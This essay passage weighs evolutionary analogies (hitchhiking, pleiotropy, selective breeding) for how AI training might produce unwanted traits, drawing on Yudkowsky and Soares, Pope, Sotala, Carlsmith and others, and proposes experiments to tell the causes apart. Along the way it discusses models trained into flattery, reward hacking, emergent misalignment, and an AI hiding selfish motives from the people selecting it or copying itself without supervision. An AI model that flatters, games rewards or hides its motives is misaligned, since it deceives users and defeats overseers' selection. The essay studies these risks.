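If the second step refers to hitchhiking, it is mostly false of a single training run. Plain gradient descent doesn't change parts of the network that never affect the loss, and the credit that reinforcement learning assigns by accident tends to cancel out over many answers. The theorems that relate gradient descent to selection don't support this step, because they describe only average changes.

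The second step can be true when developers choose among finished models and build on the winner. Suppose a company has 20 candidate models, one of which has a hidden flaw that doesn't affect its test score. If the company deploys all 20, it will have one flawed system. If it deploys 20 copies of the best scorer, there is a 95 per cent chance that none has the flaw and a 5 per cent chance that all do. The expected number of flawed systems is one in both cases.

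Hitchhiking supports the claim that a model could have almost any unwanted trait, but it gives no reason to think that selection makes harmful traits more likely. Hitchhiking does make it more likely that every system has the same flaw, which is a serious problem if the systems are supposed to check one another's work.

### If the traits are side effects

If the second step means pleiotropy, it is true within a single training run, because many behaviours share parameters. But it then no longer supports the claim that selection can carry along arbitrary traits. Training models to be warmer barely affected most models' performance in mathematics, and the harmful effects of narrow fine-tuning weakened as questions became less like the training examples.

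The traits have to be related in the network, but a person may not see the connection. Few people would have guessed that lists of numbers could transmit a preference for owls. Side effects can also be good, as when training on correct health advice nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The fourth step therefore needs evidence about which traits change and in which direction.

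The pleiotropy version of the argument is more worrying than the hitchhiking version. Whether a hitchhiking trait appears depends on luck, but a side effect of shared parameters should recur whenever developers train a similar model in the same way. The side effect may also grow as they train harder for the trait they want.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, defended something close to the second step in an online discussion. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so the need to hide from prey didn't stop tigers from becoming highly visible to humans. Breeders who wanted the faces of bulldogs and pugs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. The staff member expects AI systems to change in many more unmonitored ways, because they are less constrained than dogs.

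Both examples involve related traits. The tiger has one coat, which looks different to deer and to people. A bulldog's short skull crowds its airways, so a vet who knew the anatomy could have predicted the breathing problems. Crossbreeding couldn't separate the flat face from the narrow airway as easily as it separated the Dalmatian's spots from its uric acid.

A critic in the same discussion objected to the idea that training could produce any of the countless networks that fit the data. Training favours simple functions, so it seems better to ask whether the simplest function that fits is harmful. Sometimes it is, as when general misalignment fitted the bad medical advice better than a narrow habit did.

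### Drives that worked in training

Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument doesn't depend on the second step. A chapter of their 2025 book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, uses squirrels to explain the idea. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so selection favoured an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but that would take a much more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors first had to survive without one.

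People's taste for sweet food has a similar history. Sweetness used to be a good sign of nutrition, and a liking for it was easier to evolve than an understanding of nutrition. Now that people can make sweets, the tastiest food is often unhealthy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people like and what is nutritious became a large one when technology changed, and that he expects the same of AI systems that are helpful today.

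According to the supplement, gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the scored behaviour. Training often rewarded language models for flattery, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that models now have something like an urge to flatter. The training data also fit two goals, being helpful and getting the user to say the answer was helpful.

None of these urges is a passenger or a pleiotropic side effect. Hiding nuts kept the squirrels alive and flattery earned the high scores, so in Sober's terms there was selection *for* both. The argument requires only that two mechanisms produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later, so it applies to a single network as well as to a population. But it gives reason to expect only traits that would have scored well in training.

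The book's best-known example is about how predictable such traits are. *And it was surprisingly good* recounts how Yudkowsky imagined aliens who study human evolution and predict that people will want bear fat with honey and salt. People invented ice cream instead. The post's author made the dish and found it surprisingly good. The aliens would have been wrong about the particular food but right that people would like fat and sugar. Whether such a prediction is accurate enough depends on how much damage an error in the details can do.

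The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that developers have advantages evolution lacked. They can look inside a model, shape its behaviour in detail, and test it in many environments, including ones designed to expose its faults. A defender of the book answered that the comparison with evolution was meant only to show that the link between training and motives is complicated. The book's stronger conclusion also depends on the claims that some complications are hard to find or repair, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. This is a fair reading, but it means the evolutionary examples do little to support the fourth step.

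In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may well have strange motives, but disputes how much harm would follow. He argues that models learn concepts such as honesty early, from human text, whereas evolution couldn't tie human motives to genetic fitness because humans had no concept of it. He also argues that a model doesn't need perfect goals to be safe if it reliably refuses to deceive people or seize power. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

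Yudkowsky and Soares themselves discuss the limits of the comparison in another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Natural selection had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes. They think this favoured simple solutions, such as making people genuinely friendly so that they would seem friendly. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without real friendliness.

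The fine-tuning experiments suggest that this contrast is too sharp. Gradient descent could have stored bad medical advice as a separate pattern, but instead it changed the model's behaviour in general. If harmful training generalises this widely, good training might too.

### Whether human evolution is evidence

Quintin Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical event in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its alignment fails to keep up. People who expect one often point to how quickly human abilities grew beyond their evolutionary origins.

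Pope attributes that speed to how much learning evolution had been wasting. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genome once. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture let people pass some of their learning on, so a huge amount that would have been lost could accumulate across generations. Developers don't train billions of small learners and delete them after each step, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of progress for AI.

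Pope makes a related point about goals. He argues that an ancestral human and a modern one are the products of two separate training runs in different environments, so a person who grows up eating ice cream is not an example of a finished system misbehaving in a new setting. He concludes that people should stop citing an evolutionary event, even as an illustration, once its cause is known and doesn't apply to AI. As an analogy, he says carmakers have nothing to learn from a company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps.

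By this rule, explanations of a single training run should not use hitchhiking, because its cause is missing there. They can use pleiotropy, since networks do have shared parameters. But the evidence that shared parameters cause side effects comes from experiments on networks, and only the term comes from evolutionary biology.

One reply keeps the example of human motives but replaces evolution with an imagined designer, who gives people a learning brain, a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. They still end up with astrology, video games and drugs that suppress their appetite. In this story a human lifetime corresponds to a training run, so Pope's objection about two levels of learning no longer applies. The story is a good reason to expect surprises, but it gives no estimate of how harmful they would be.

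Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI alignment, questions whether evolution had a goal for humans to abandon. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. Each moth has two copies of a gene, which can be a light or a dark allele:

| Alleles | Moths | Share that he breeds from |
|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 100% |
| One of each | 48 | 75% |
| Two dark | 16 | 50% |

If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark one goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. Sotala was selecting for light colour rather than for fitness, which only measures how strongly he favoured each allele.

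Sotala thinks natural selection favoured particular traits, such as caring for children, and that people still have them. Foragers limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception, so small families are not new. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them, though he is wary of arguing from evolution at all.

One critic replied that moths in nature change colour because colour affects survival, so survival better describes the target. Another pointed out that a man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, at almost no cost, but hardly any men do. In response to the first critic, Sotala accepted that a trained system may depart from its intended goal when its circumstances change, but denied that human history shows the departure will be so large that the goal becomes unrecognisable.

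Sotala's distinction weakens the inference from contraception to AI but doesn't affect the second step. If the light allele also weakened the moths' eyesight, poor eyesight would spread too, without changing any number in his calculation.

### Breeding and domestication

The January 2026 post that proposed selective breeding as a better comparison gives an optimistic account of dog breeding. According to the post, breeding gave dogs a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and most attacks come from breeds that people selected for aggression. As with the farm foxes, however, a list of differences between dogs and wolves doesn't show which ones came from selection for tameness.

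The post's stronger point is that a network can represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion", and training can connect that idea to behaviour, whereas a dog's genome contains nothing comparable. But the post concedes that emergent misalignment has no obvious parallel in people, and that comparisons cannot replace experiments.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, includes two cases of selective breeding that went wrong. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects began eating larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist answers that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for.

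The optimist is right about these two cases, because selection favoured both traits directly rather than carrying them along. Eating larvae makes a population smaller, and bullying helps a hen lay more eggs than her neighbours, so both meet the breeder's criterion, much as reward hacking meets a developer's. Scoring whole coops instead of single hens would remove the advantage of bullying. But a better score would not have revealed the Dalmatian's uric acid unless someone had thought to measure it.

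Hendrycks expects AI systems to become selfish because they meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet these conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient. They argue that selfishness is typical of blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces. They consider AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which ones to copy and develop further.

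They don't equate domesticated with safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

A selfish AI might also hide its motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection is a good one against the claim that selection would build up selfishness gradually. But pleiotropy could produce the first selfish motive as a side effect of training for something else, and a model that hid the motive well could then pass it on.

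Controlling reproduction doesn't prevent such side effects. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders, who knew nothing about the molecules involved, sometimes produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene. They compare the breeders' ignorance to developers' poor understanding of what happens inside a network. These side effects don't undermine their case against selfishness, but that case doesn't refute the second step.

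### What the comparison predicts

In another online discussion, a critic asked whether comparing AI with evolution predicts anything apart from disaster. The comparison doesn't explain why one optimizer works better than another, while comparisons with the brain have suggested network designs that worked.

Supporters offered several parallels between neural network training and evolution. Networks that learn a second task often forget the first, just as species lose structures they no longer need. Networks trained to resist misleading inputs usually do worse on ordinary ones, just as normal bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant bacteria when there are no antibiotics. The critic replied that it is easy to find parallels for facts that are already known.

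The objection succeeds against the broad comparison. Hitchhiking and pleiotropy are more specific, and they predict different results for two experiments:

| Source of the unwanted trait | Separate the traits in the training data | Repeat the training with new random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Association in that data | Trait disappears | Trait recurs if the data are unchanged |
| Passenger in a chosen model | Little change | Trait varies from run to run |
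| Shared parameters | Trait remains | Trait recurs |

The second experiment resembles the comparison of yeast populations, in which useful mutations recurred and the passenger did not. If a habit appears by chance in a tenth of training runs, the probability of finding it in five out of five runs is 1 in 100,000. Emergent misalignment has recurred in many models, so it is very unlikely to be a passenger. The runs have to be independent, though, because fine-tuning the same model five times would reproduce any quirk it already had.

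An experiment with a simulated mouse illustrates the first prediction. Researchers trained the mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. If the association between cheese and corner in the training data caused this habit, moving the cheese in some of the training mazes should prevent it. But ordinary statistics makes the same prediction, so confirming it would provide little support for the genetic model.

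The test is also harder to interpret than in breeding, where recombination separates two alleles without selecting against either. A maze with cheese on the left separates the cheese from the corner, but it also penalises a mouse that goes right. The habit might therefore disappear whatever its cause, because developers can train against a pleiotropic side effect too.

A better design removes the association from the training data without adding examples that oppose the side effect. For example, developers might suspect that warm models accept false beliefs because the warm replies they were trained on agreed with users more often. The developers could write a warm and a cold version of every reply, with the same content, and train one model on each set. If the difference in agreement was the only cause, the two models should be equally accurate.

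Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment came close to this design, and the warm models were less accurate than the cold ones. If the rewriting changed only the tone and not the content, the link between warmth and error was already in the models before fine-tuning. It could have come from associations in the pre-training text, and removing those would mean training a new model from scratch.
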